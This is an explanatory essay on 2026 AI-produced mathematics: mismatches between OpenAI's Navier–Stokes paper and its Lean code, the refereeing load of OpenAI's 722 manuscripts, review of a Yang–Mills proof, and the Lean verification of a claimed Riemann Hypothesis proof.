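In this case a reader can confirm that the paper's bound is right. Only one step needs care, which is showing that dividing by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂ adds at most one power of the frequency. Multiplying this divisor by k₂ − (√2 + 1)k₁ gives k₂² − 2k₁k₂ − k₁², a whole number that can't be 0 because √2 is irrational, so its absolute value is at least 1. The second factor is at most a constant times the frequency in absolute value, so the divisor is at least a constant divided by the frequency. The rest is a standard calculation with Fourier series.

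The extra derivative also did not harm the theorem, because the complete Lean proof works with m + 5. It could matter to someone who used the lemma for another purpose. For example, if F = sin(2πn·y₁)/n⁴, where y₁ is one of the two coordinates, the first four derivatives stay below a fixed limit as n grows, but the fifth grows in proportion to n. For m = 0, the paper's lemma therefore gives a bound that does not depend on n, while the Lean version gives a bound that grows with n.

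### A different bound on the pressure

The other documented mismatch is in the part of the paper that rules out alternative flows. OpenAI constructs one flow that blows up, but statement C, as *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) explains it, requires every smooth flow of bounded energy with the same start and force to break down. The proof must therefore rule out a second flow that continues forever. Lemma 10.5 helps by comparing two solutions and showing that w, the difference between their velocities, is 0 everywhere.

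The argument follows the energy of w inside a large ball of radius R and then lets R grow. Some energy can cross the edge of the ball, partly because of the difference in pressure between the two flows. Inequality (10.19) limits the pressure's share. Write B for the size of w in the region and A for how sharply w changes from place to place there. C is a constant that doesn't depend on R. The limits are:

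- In the paper: (C/R)·[(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)]
- In the Lean code: C·[(B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)]

The last term is the same in both bounds once the brackets are multiplied out. The rest differs, and A appears only in the Lean bound. The paper also bounds B in terms of A, but this inequality cannot be used to remove A from the Lean bound and recover the paper's.

The proofs differ too. Pressure at one point depends on the velocity everywhere, through an operation called the Riesz transform. The paper cites an earlier theorem about how much this operation can enlarge a function, where size is measured by integrating the function's 3/2 power. The Lean proof uses only the simpler version for squares, which follows quickly from Fourier analysis. It therefore also needs the rate at which w changes, which is how A enters the bound. The AI system may have chosen this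 route because the simpler version was easier to prove in Lean.

| | Paper | Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma 8.6: derivatives of F that need a bound | Up to order m + 4 | Up to order m + 5 |
| Lemma 8.6: how fast the terms of the sum shrink | Frequency to the power −3 | Frequency to the power −4 |
| Pressure bound: quantities used | B | A and B |
| Pressure bound: main fact about the Riesz transform | Its effect on integrals of the 3/2 power | Its effect on integrals of squares |
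| Pressure bound: when it holds | At almost every moment | At every moment |

Either bound appears to be enough for Lemma 10.5. Viscosity drains the energy of w at a rate proportional to A². Once B is bounded in terms of A, the largest term in both versions grows like A^(3/2)/R. This is smaller than A² for large A, so the viscous term can absorb it, and the remainder tends to zero as R grows. This explains why the replacement did not harm the theorem, but someone still has to check the paper's own argument to establish that its inequality is true.

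### How hard the mismatches are to find

Hansen's team needed two weeks of detailed checking to find the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova. The Lean code uses different names from the paper throughout, and a search for the theorem that corresponds to a particular inequality may turn up several candidates. Bastounis and colleagues found further variants of the pressure bound, including one that Lean checks but that the final theorem apparently does not use.

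Bastounis and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra about both passages. It described each mismatch correctly in a little over three minutes. But they had told it which lemma or inequality to look at and that they suspected a mistranslation, so this doesn't test whether it could have found the mismatches alone. The result does suggest that an AI system could compare a paper and its code one lemma at a time, leaving people to judge the differences it reports. They link to an experiment of this kind. They also predict that the companion proof for the Euler equations contains substantial mistranslations, though their examination of it is only preliminary.

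Checks by AI systems can also fail badly. In spring 2026 Meta claimed that its software had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems did most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy, whom Bastounis and colleagues quote, wrote on the Lean community's chat server that he could not find a single one without a fatal error.

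### Whether faithful translation is impossible in principle

Bastounis and colleagues also claim that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is harder than the Halting problem. The Halting problem is to write a program that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program can exist.

Their argument begins with an imaginary textbook that takes a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0, and defines s as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. The textbook then sets r = 1/(s + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This remark is trivial algebra, but it makes sense only if s exists.

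The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0. An AI system can still produce code that Lean accepts by using a function that returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The code then treats s as 0 and r as 1, and the identity holds. Lean's default value hides the problem, as it does with division by zero.

To avoid such mistakes in every case, a translator would have to decide whether s exists. Even for a single value of n, deciding whether the equation has a solution can be as hard as the halting problem. Suppose a device could answer that question instantly. Someone could use it to try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, stopping at the first equation with no solution. But if every equation had a solution, the search would never end, so it would never show that s does not exist. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm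 can decide every case, even with such a device, when there are at least nine unknowns besides n.

They then complicate the definition of s by adding layers of "for every number" and "there is a number", each of which makes the problem harder. They conclude informally that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". They make this precise with the Solvability Complexity Index, which counts how many nested limits a computer needs to reach the answer. The Halting problem has index 1, because a computer can run a program for ever longer and change its answer from "no" to "yes" if the program stops. A translator that always gave a correct answer would have to solve problems with every finite index from 2 upwards.

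The theorem looks sound, but it covers an infinite family of texts and implies little about any one of them. Programmers regularly prove that particular programs stop, even though no method works for every program. OpenAI's paper has finitely many definitions, and readers can ask whether the object each one defines exists. Neither documented mismatch involves an undecidable problem. The paper's inequalities have a clear meaning, but the Lean code proves different ones.

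The theorem applies to any algorithm, not only AI, and rules out automatic translation that always gives an answer and is never wrong. A translator could still decline to translate a passage when it can't determine whether the passage makes sense. It could also make the existence of s an explicit hypothesis in the Lean theorem, so that a reader sees what the textbook assumed. The more practical concern is that current systems stop as soon as Lean accepts their code, and would do so even if every ambiguity were easy to resolve.

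### What remains unchecked in the paper

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows OpenAI's theorem to be correct, and make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy between the code and the paper. According to Hindustan Times, the company says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

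That is a plausible explanation, especially since a different model did the formalisation. Two correct proofs would also make the theorem more secure than one. But if the proofs are distinct, Lean has checked only the one in the code, so referees still need to check the one in the paper.

The study's abstract slightly overstates the problem when it says that the process may offer "no confidence" in the original argument. Lean's acceptance of the code guarantees nothing about the paper, but the code still provides some evidence for the paper's argument. Bastounis and colleagues could match passages of the paper to theorems in the code, and the code proves Lemma 8.6 with one extra derivative, which makes a serious error in that lemma unlikely. The code provides less evidence for the pressure bound, where it uses a different argument from the paper.

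By the end of September, *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) and *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) had cited both OpenAI's paper and its Lean code. An author who needs only the fact that blow-up occurs can mostly ignore the mismatch between the two and rely on the formal theorem, provided that someone has checked its statement. But an author who borrows an inequality from the paper must check the written proof, or find the version that Lean checked and see whether it is strong enough.

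Mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR that OpenAI's paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. A student who learned a false lemma from it could waste months trying to extend the method, even though the main theorem was true. Bastounis and colleagues add that wrong arguments in the literature would harm future AI systems trained on it.

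Some of the rewriting has begun. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) gives what they call a readable version of the vortex construction, with a new model to explain the vortex's inner core. They claim no original mathematical contribution, but rewriting the argument required them to work through it, as a referee would for much of a review. A companion paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), covers the rapid oscillations that cancel the remaining error. It appeared in November and still cites OpenAI's manuscript of 8 September.

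OpenAI could make this work easier by publishing a list that links each numbered lemma to its Lean theorem and notes any differences. Correcting Lemma 8.6 to match the code would take a few words. For the pressure bound, someone would have to write out the Lean argument in ordinary mathematics and then check that the text matches the code. Kevin Buzzard told a Royal Society meeting on 29 October that the AI laboratories are doing only one part of the job, Hindustan Times reported.

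If Alpöge and Buckmaster's result without an outside force is right, it should also establish statement C, because C allows the force to be zero. This second proof would give mathematicians another reason to believe OpenAI's theorem, but they would still have to check the lemmas in OpenAI's paper.

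## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and the supply of referees

Hansen's team spent two weeks comparing one paper with its code. On 6 October 2026, the day their study appeared, OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts, mostly produced by an unreleased AI model. More than half of the results came without a formal proof, so anyone relying on one of those results has to read the argument to check it.

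### The release and the first withdrawals

OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families. A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, so OpenAI did not claim to have solved 722 separate problems. The results came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This average may leave out the computing spent on problems the model failed to solve.

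OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one invalidated its argument and a construction that the other two relied on. Accounts differ on who found the error. OpenAI says an internal audit found it, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A kernel would have rejected a formal version of the faulty argument.

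The company also revised 14 other manuscripts within two days. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and a fix to an outdated citation among the changes. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. Some of the revisions were minor, but the true error rate could be much higher because two days is very little time to read 722 manuscripts.

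The Indian Express, using figures from OpenAI's repository, reported that 300 of the 719 remaining results (about 42%) had a formal proof in Lean and 419 did not. OpenAI promised to add more formal proofs. On 29 November Infobae still gave 42% and three withdrawals, though it may have been repeating October's figures.

Even the 42% is probably too high, because some of the Lean code does not state the main theorem. Buzzard counted about 38 such cases in 290. If that rate is typical of the 300, about 39 of them have no formal proof of their main claim, which raises the total number of manuscripts without one to 458.

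### The hours an audit would take

A simple formula gives the number of hours people would need to audit a release like this. Let p be the number of results and f the share with a formal proof. A result without a formal proof needs a full audit of its argument, which takes h hours. A result with one needs only an audit of its formal statement and definitions, which takes s hours. The load is then

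p × [(1 − f) × h + f × s]

This estimate assumes that a full audit takes 40 hours and a statement audit takes two. The 419 unformalised results then need 16,760 hours and the 300 formalised ones need 600, for a total of 17,360. Without any formal proofs the total would be 28,760 hours, so formalising 42% of the results reduces the load by about 40%.

The table gives the total hours for other assumptions:

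| Hours per full audit (h) | No formal proofs | 300 formal proofs, s = 2 | 300 formal proofs, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,190 | 4,790 | 7,190 |
| 40 | 28,760 | 17,360 | 19,760 |
| 100 | 71,900 | 42,500 | 44,900 |

Each extra hour per full audit adds 419 hours to the load, and each extra hour per statement audit adds 300. The share of the work that formalisation saves is f × (1 − s/h). This share can't exceed f, so formalisation would save at most 42% of the work even if people could check statements instantly. If a statement takes as long to audit as a proof, as in the last column of the first row, formalisation saves no time.

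Formalising more results would reduce the checking load far more than reading statements faster would. If a full audit takes 40 hours (h) and a statement audit takes 2 (s), a release with a formal proof of every result would need only 1,438 hours, less than a year's work for one person. But if 39 of the existing formal proofs are of the wrong theorem, the load rises from 17,360 to 18,920 hours, because those results need a full audit as well as the statement audit that reveals the problem.

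Reviewers could also begin with one main result from each of the 372 families. If 42% of these had formal proofs, the work would take about 9,000 hours. The withdrawals in October support this order, since checking one manuscript was enough to decide what happened to two others. But this approach would leave many of the consequences and alternative proofs unchecked.

The formula applies only to readers who want to know whether the theorems are true. As with the Navier–Stokes paper, a formal proof may use a different argument from the one in the accompanying text. Someone who wants to rely on the written arguments would have to audit all of them, which would bring the total back up to 28,760 hours.

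### Enough hours, but too few specialists

At 1,800 working hours a year, 17,360 hours is nearly ten work-years. The world's mathematicians could easily supply that much time. More than 8,000 people signed a statement criticising OpenAI's handling of the Navier–Stokes announcement, according to Infobae. If each of them gave two hours and ten minutes, they would cover all the hours needed.

But few people can check any particular manuscript. Buzzard looked at 30 in his own area, number theory. According to Infobae, he told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof. If that one was among the seven, auditing the seven would take him 242 hours on the same assumptions, or six full working weeks. His sample also suggests that formal proofs are much rarer in some fields than the overall rate of 42%. Choosing what to read also takes time. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo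 of the University of Connecticut said it was overwhelming to go through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages.

The assumed 40 hours is also too low for the hardest papers. To finish OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper in that time, a referee would have to read about four pages an hour, including every calculation. Short manuscripts that use familiar methods may need only a day or two, so the average could be anywhere in the table's range.

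These figures are for a single release. If OpenAI published as many results every month, with the same share formalised, auditing them would take about 116 people working full-time. The model's work is much easier to expand, because a company can run many copies at once. At three hours each, the 719 results took the equivalent of about 2,160 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, told The Indian Express that "the journal economy will collapse" if a model of Fields Medal standard becomes available for $100 a month. The reasoning behind this prediction is plausible. Journals rely on mathematicians to referee one another's work, usually without pay. This works while a paper takes much longer to write than to check. If a model can write a paper in three hours and a referee still needs a week to check it, a few enthusiastic authors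 could submit enough papers to occupy every referee all year.

### Five physicists and 1,147 pages

For its next major announcement, OpenAI gave the material to a small committee instead of publishing everything at once. The committee's work gives some idea of how long a statement audit can take.

The announcement concerned Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions agree extremely well with experiments, but nobody had given the theory a rigorous mathematical foundation. Doing so is one part of a Clay Millennium Prize problem, and the other is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have solved only the first part.

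Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that the company's model wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language on 9 September and that the Lean version was finished on 16 October. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October but did not publish the 1,147-page proof. Five physicists, led by David Gross, were to examine the material first. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consults about its releases, called for immediate publication.

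On 3 November Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the committee was checking that the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code were the standard ones, and that the code agreed with the informal treatment. A week later the committee declared itself satisfied and published the code, which is about a million lines long. Its members did not claim to fully understand the long written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

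The check was worth doing because it found two faults that Lean could not have caught. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues report that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work the construction depends on.

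The committee took 15 days to reach its verdict on the code. If each member worked on it for two hours a day on ten of those days, the audit took 100 hours in total, or 50 times the two hours assumed in the formula. Most theorems need far less work, but if 30 of OpenAI's 300 formalised results each needed 100 hours, the statement audits would take 3,540 hours in total instead of 600. A full audit of the written Yang–Mills proof would be a much larger job, since a reader who spent 40 hours on it would have only about two minutes a page.

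Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, disputes that the theorem solves even the first part of the Clay problem. The problem's official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes existence proofs by "compactness" unless other methods also establish properties of the limit. A compactness argument shows that a list of approximations must contain a sequence that approaches a limit. For example, any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sequence that closes in on a single number, but this fact doesn't identify the number. Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) argues that OpenAI has produced this kind of proof without separately establishing a mass gap or anything comparable.

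The committee nevertheless judged that the proof met the existence requirement, according to Mint. Jaffe is on the committee, so his judgement about what the problem requires deserves some weight. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". Both sides could accept every line of the Lean code and still disagree, because the dispute is about what the Clay problem requires. To settle it, experts would have to compare the properties the formal theorem establishes with those the official description requires, which they can now do because the code is public.

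The committee released the rest of the material on 25 November, including the 1,147 pages, and marked each item as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is valuable because it lets a group publish a proof together with an account of what it establishes. They compare this to the preprint server arXiv, which holds submissions for a few days while moderators examine them. But they accept that the physics community should decide on such a policy, and until it has discussed the matter, they will not delay further releases.

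A commenter on Woit's blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* replied that arXiv doesn't publish a paper's title and abstract while withholding the paper. The objection is fair because the committee's experience supports checking a proof before anyone announces it, and OpenAI had already announced the result. For about a month, newspapers could report the claim but outside experts couldn't read the written argument. Withholding it also became much less useful once the Lean code was out, because according to Woit, other people began using AI agents to produce similar documents from the code within hours.

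### How mathematicians choose what to read

Few mathematicians have a committee to help them, so they need quick ways to decide which manuscripts deserve their time, and some judge by the writing. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, a Portuguese version of her article, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. He found it so hard to follow that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

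This filter takes minutes, but it can reject a correct proof because a machine explained it badly. It may also become less useful as models learn to write better. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the manuscripts he looked at cited other authors better, Infobae reports. Good citations make a paper more useful, but they are weak evidence that its proof is right.

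Requiring a formal proof would be a stricter filter. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have started by announcing the manuscripts verified in Lean, Infobae reports. On the assumptions used above, people would then have begun with about 600 hours of statement audits. Woit, who is scathing about OpenAI's physics, writes in the comments on *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that a Lean proof of something new and important is a sign that the accompanying paper may be worth digging through. He would ignore long AI-written physics papers without such a proof and wait for a short paper that clearly explains a new idea.

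Asking for a formal proof also moves much of the work back to the people who produced the result. The delay need not be long. The Navier–Stokes code took less than a day, and the Yang–Mills formalisation was ready 37 days after the informal proof. But this requirement works badly in fields where Mathlib lacks the basic definitions, such as the study of Lie groups. A correct result there might have to wait for someone to write the definitions, which experts would then have to check.

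OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT said that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate its results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. This is sensible for claims about the model's ability, but it doesn't affect whether the theorems are true, because a valid proof is valid even if the company had help finding it.

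### Whether AI reviewers could clear the backlog

AI systems may be able to check proofs as well as write them, but a single verdict is not much use without an independent check of the proof to establish whether the verdict is right. For example, Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the more prominent results, and the response described the proof as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to Superinteressante.

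Measured error rates are more informative. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 detected 91% of errors in formal statements. Finding a mistake in a long written proof is a different task, so the figure can only illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose that 5% of the 419 unformalised results, or 21, have a serious error. A reviewer that caught 91% of the errors would find 19 and miss two. If it also raised three false alarms per manuscript, there would be 1,257 false alarms. If a person could check each alarm in an hour, the work would take under 1,300 hours, compared with 16,760 for full audits. The saving would disappear if each alarm took about 13 hours, which is possible if the objections are vague or concern difficult steps.

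So AI reviewers could save people a lot of time, but their approval would be weaker evidence of correctness than a formal proof. In this example, about 0.5% of the manuscripts that passed would still be wrong. That rate is excellent for someone deciding what to read. But if a later paper relied on ten such results, there would be nearly a 5% chance that at least one was wrong, assuming the errors were independent. The sign error in October shows how one mistake can affect several manuscripts.

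The real rates could easily be worse. A subtle mistake in a long proof may be harder to find than a missing condition in a statement of a few lines. A reviewing model may also miss the same kinds of mistakes that the model that wrote the proof tends to make, just as Lean checkers by different authors can share bugs.

OpenAI's repository could be used for a small test of AI reviewers. The company keeps earlier versions of corrected manuscripts public, according to The Free Press Journal. Researchers could give an AI reviewer the original versions of the 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised, mixed with others that have formal proofs, and count the errors it finds and its false alarms. They would need a model that had not seen the corrections. Seventeen cases are too few for a precise rate, and some of the revisions didn't fix a mathematical error, but the test would use the kind of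 proofs that AI reviewers would need to check.

A better use of AI is to write formal proofs of the remaining 419 results, because people would not have to trust the model's judgement. They would still have to read the statements, which would take 838 hours at two hours each. Some attempts would presumably fail because the original proof is wrong or the definitions are missing, and reviewers could concentrate on those results.

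### The dispute over publishing everything at once

OpenAI says it released the manuscripts for scientific progress and transparency. In the repository, it describes them as raw research data, not polished papers, and warns that some results without formal proofs may contain errors. It has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major results produced by AI.

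Early publication has advantages. A mathematician who is about to spend a year on an open problem would want to know about a possible solution, even an unreliable one. Outside readers can also find errors that the company missed. Infobae reports that Sutherland, despite his criticism, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable. Michael Douglas of Harvard, a member of the Yang–Mills committee, said that the day of the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and he ranked it above the Navier–Stokes result.

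The main objection is that OpenAI left the checking to other people. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, told The Indian Express that one does not simply hand the community a deluge of unverified proofs and expect researchers to check them as unpaid labour. She added that the proofs might not even have been written for human readers.

Nobody is obliged to read the manuscripts, but a doctoral student working on one of the problems has to find out whether the claimed solution is right, or risk spending years on a result that already exists. The student's supervisor and any future referee face the same question. OpenAI could afford to pay for the checking. At $100,000 a work-year, the round figure used above for Flyspeck, 17,360 hours would cost just under $1 million. Money would not quickly create more specialists, but it could free some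 existing ones from other duties.

OpenAI also withheld information that would help people judge the results. It published the number of problems attempted and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, but not the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Its advisory group had recommended disclosing prompts and computing costs, according to Engadget. Sutherland also wants the company to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. That list would show mathematicians which kinds of problem are hard for the model.

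According to Infobae, the Association for Human Mathematics called the release of more than 700 files at once a display of power rather than scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. A boycott might push the company to formalise more results before releasing them. But if mathematicians also stopped reporting errors, the mistakes would stay in the repository longer, and other people and future AI models could repeat them.

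A formal proof and a clear explanation for every manuscript would greatly weaken all of these complaints, but not Terence Tao's. The Indian Express reports that in a Caltech lecture on 9 October, "Math 2.0", he argued that further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone is now harmful to the long-term health of mathematics. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people find their way but are not the destination. Mathematicians often learn more from failed attempts and partial progress than from the final solution. If an AI system finds that solution too quickly, they may never explore the other approaches or have the ideas those would have led to.

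Some solutions open up new work. On 26 October OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. According to Hindustan Times, the disproof, if correct, would reopen questions about how quickly computers can do such tasks. Researchers who had assumed the hypothesis would then have to reconsider their results. A solved problem can also still be worth studying, since mathematicians can look for a different proof.

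But mathematicians need a reason to spend years on a problem a machine has already solved. Pingali said that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt. The harm Tao describes depends partly on what universities and journals reward. If they gave more credit for explaining an AI-written proof, or for finding a simpler one, young mathematicians could still build careers on solved problems. They would also do some of the checking that OpenAI's manuscripts need.

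## The Riemann Hypothesis proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a claimed formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude and released it without a paper, whereas OpenAI had released hundreds of papers without formal proofs. The release consists of a four-page note and, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

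At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 48,000 hours to read the code, or 27 working years of 1,800 hours. Ten seconds is an optimistic guess, since it leaves no time to look anything up. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one of the files contains any comments.

Alpöge doesn't claim to understand all of the proof. He began serious work on 6 October, found the main idea on 15 November and had a more general theorem the next day, according to HeadTopics. He chose the direction, but says Claude far outpaced him near the end. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his admission that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He says he has little mastery of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups. Much of the argument depends on these highly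 symmetric functions, which are related to the modular forms in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

People had good reasons to be suspicious. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that somebody claims a proof every year and almost all the claims are wrong. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (thezvi) reports that five weeks earlier Terence Tao had said the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050. Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before the announcement, though Alpöge denied that this explained the timing. But anyone with a large enough computer could check the code without trusting Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic.

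### The hypothesis as Mathlib states it

The Riemann zeta function ζ takes a complex number s, which has a real part and an imaginary part. When the real part is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …. The function has one natural extension to every other complex number except 1. The hypothesis concerns the zeros, the values of s for which ζ(s) = 0, because they determine how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

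Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, shown here with a remark added to each clause:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                           -- take any complex number s
    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)           -- that is a zero of the function,
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))  -- leaving out −2, −4, −6 and so on
    (_ : s ≠ 1),                      -- and the point with no value;
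    s.re = 1 / 2                      -- then its real part is one half
```

Mathematicians have long known that −2, −4, −6 and so on are zeros, which they call trivial. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the `+ 1` makes the list begin at −2. The 1/2 in the last line is ordinary division because both sides of the equation are real numbers. With natural numbers, Lean would round it down to 0.

At s = 1 the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Lean still needs a value there, as it does for division by zero. If that value were 0, the formal hypothesis would be false without the clause `s ≠ 1`, because 1 would count as a zero with the wrong real part. Mathlib's value is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The clause therefore doesn't change the meaning, but it saves readers from looking up the value.

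The meaning also depends on the definition of `riemannZeta`. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the function's theory and the statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. The project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. Such results are good tests of the definitions, since a badly wrong definition would probably have made the proofs fail. The work appeared well before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted the definitions to suit it.

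HeadTopics reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also used the proof to try to derive other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. Some of these are much easier for a non-specialist to read. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias published one that involves only whole numbers, exponentials and logarithms. Let Hₙ be the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true if and only if, for every n, the divisors of n add up to at most Hₙ + e^(Hₙ)·log Hₙ. For n = 6, the divisors add up to 12 and the limit is about 12.83.

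### What the generalised version covers

Two files contain the whole claim, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an interactive map of the code. One file defines four propositions, and the other proves them and Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files.

The most important of the four extends the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions. These are like the zeta function, but their numerators follow a repeating pattern called a Dirichlet character. For example, the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 gives 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, which helps mathematicians compare the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave remainder 3. The theorem is that, for every Dirichlet character, all zeros of the L-function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 have real part ½.

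The name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" can mislead readers, because mathematicians often use it for a wider statement than the one proved here. The proof does not cover the zeta functions of number fields, which are number systems larger than the fractions, though Alpöge expects his method to cover them with more time. In 1967 Christopher Hooley deduced Artin's conjecture about primitive roots from the hypothesis for these zeta functions, so the new theorem does not prove the assumption he used.

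Someone also had to read the statement of the wider theorem separately. The joint certificate from the Lean and Mathlib communities names only the Riemann Hypothesis, whose statement their experts had already vetted. The other four statements came with the release. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, published all five and explained why they correctly express the intended mathematics.

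### From release to certificate in a day

Sutherland kept a public log while he checked the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives these results for the first day:

| Check | Result | Finished on 20 November (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | 16:43 |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | No rejections | About 18:17 |
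| Run nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted after 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | 19:05 |
| Run con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted after 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | 21:19 |
| Compare the five statements, using con-leche | All five match | 21:19 |
| Run lean4lean on every file | No rejections | About 21:55 |

ITHome reports that compiling the code took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, so Sutherland evidently had a faster one. But compilation was the weakest evidence in the list, because he used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the string-handling fault that Trail of Bits exploited. Nanoda does not use the faulty code.

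Sutherland also checked that nobody had tampered with Mathlib. A modified library could have given `riemannZeta` another meaning without changing the text of the hypothesis. All 8,322 of his compiled Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte. The axiom audit found that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in which they went through Kevin Buzzard's four questions and declared full confidence in the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. A faulty or doctored build on one computer would have produced a different file. Two separate tools, Comparator and con-leche, also confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

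Several programs then checked the exported proof, including con-leche and con-ron. According to the joint statement, these two are verified checkers, with soundness proofs relative to set theory. Con-leche had only just become available. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that he had started working towards such a checker in July because AI models had become so good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel. His first attempt, a program that Claude helped him write, justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. He abandoned it because it was too slow for practical use, but part of the work was useful on its own.

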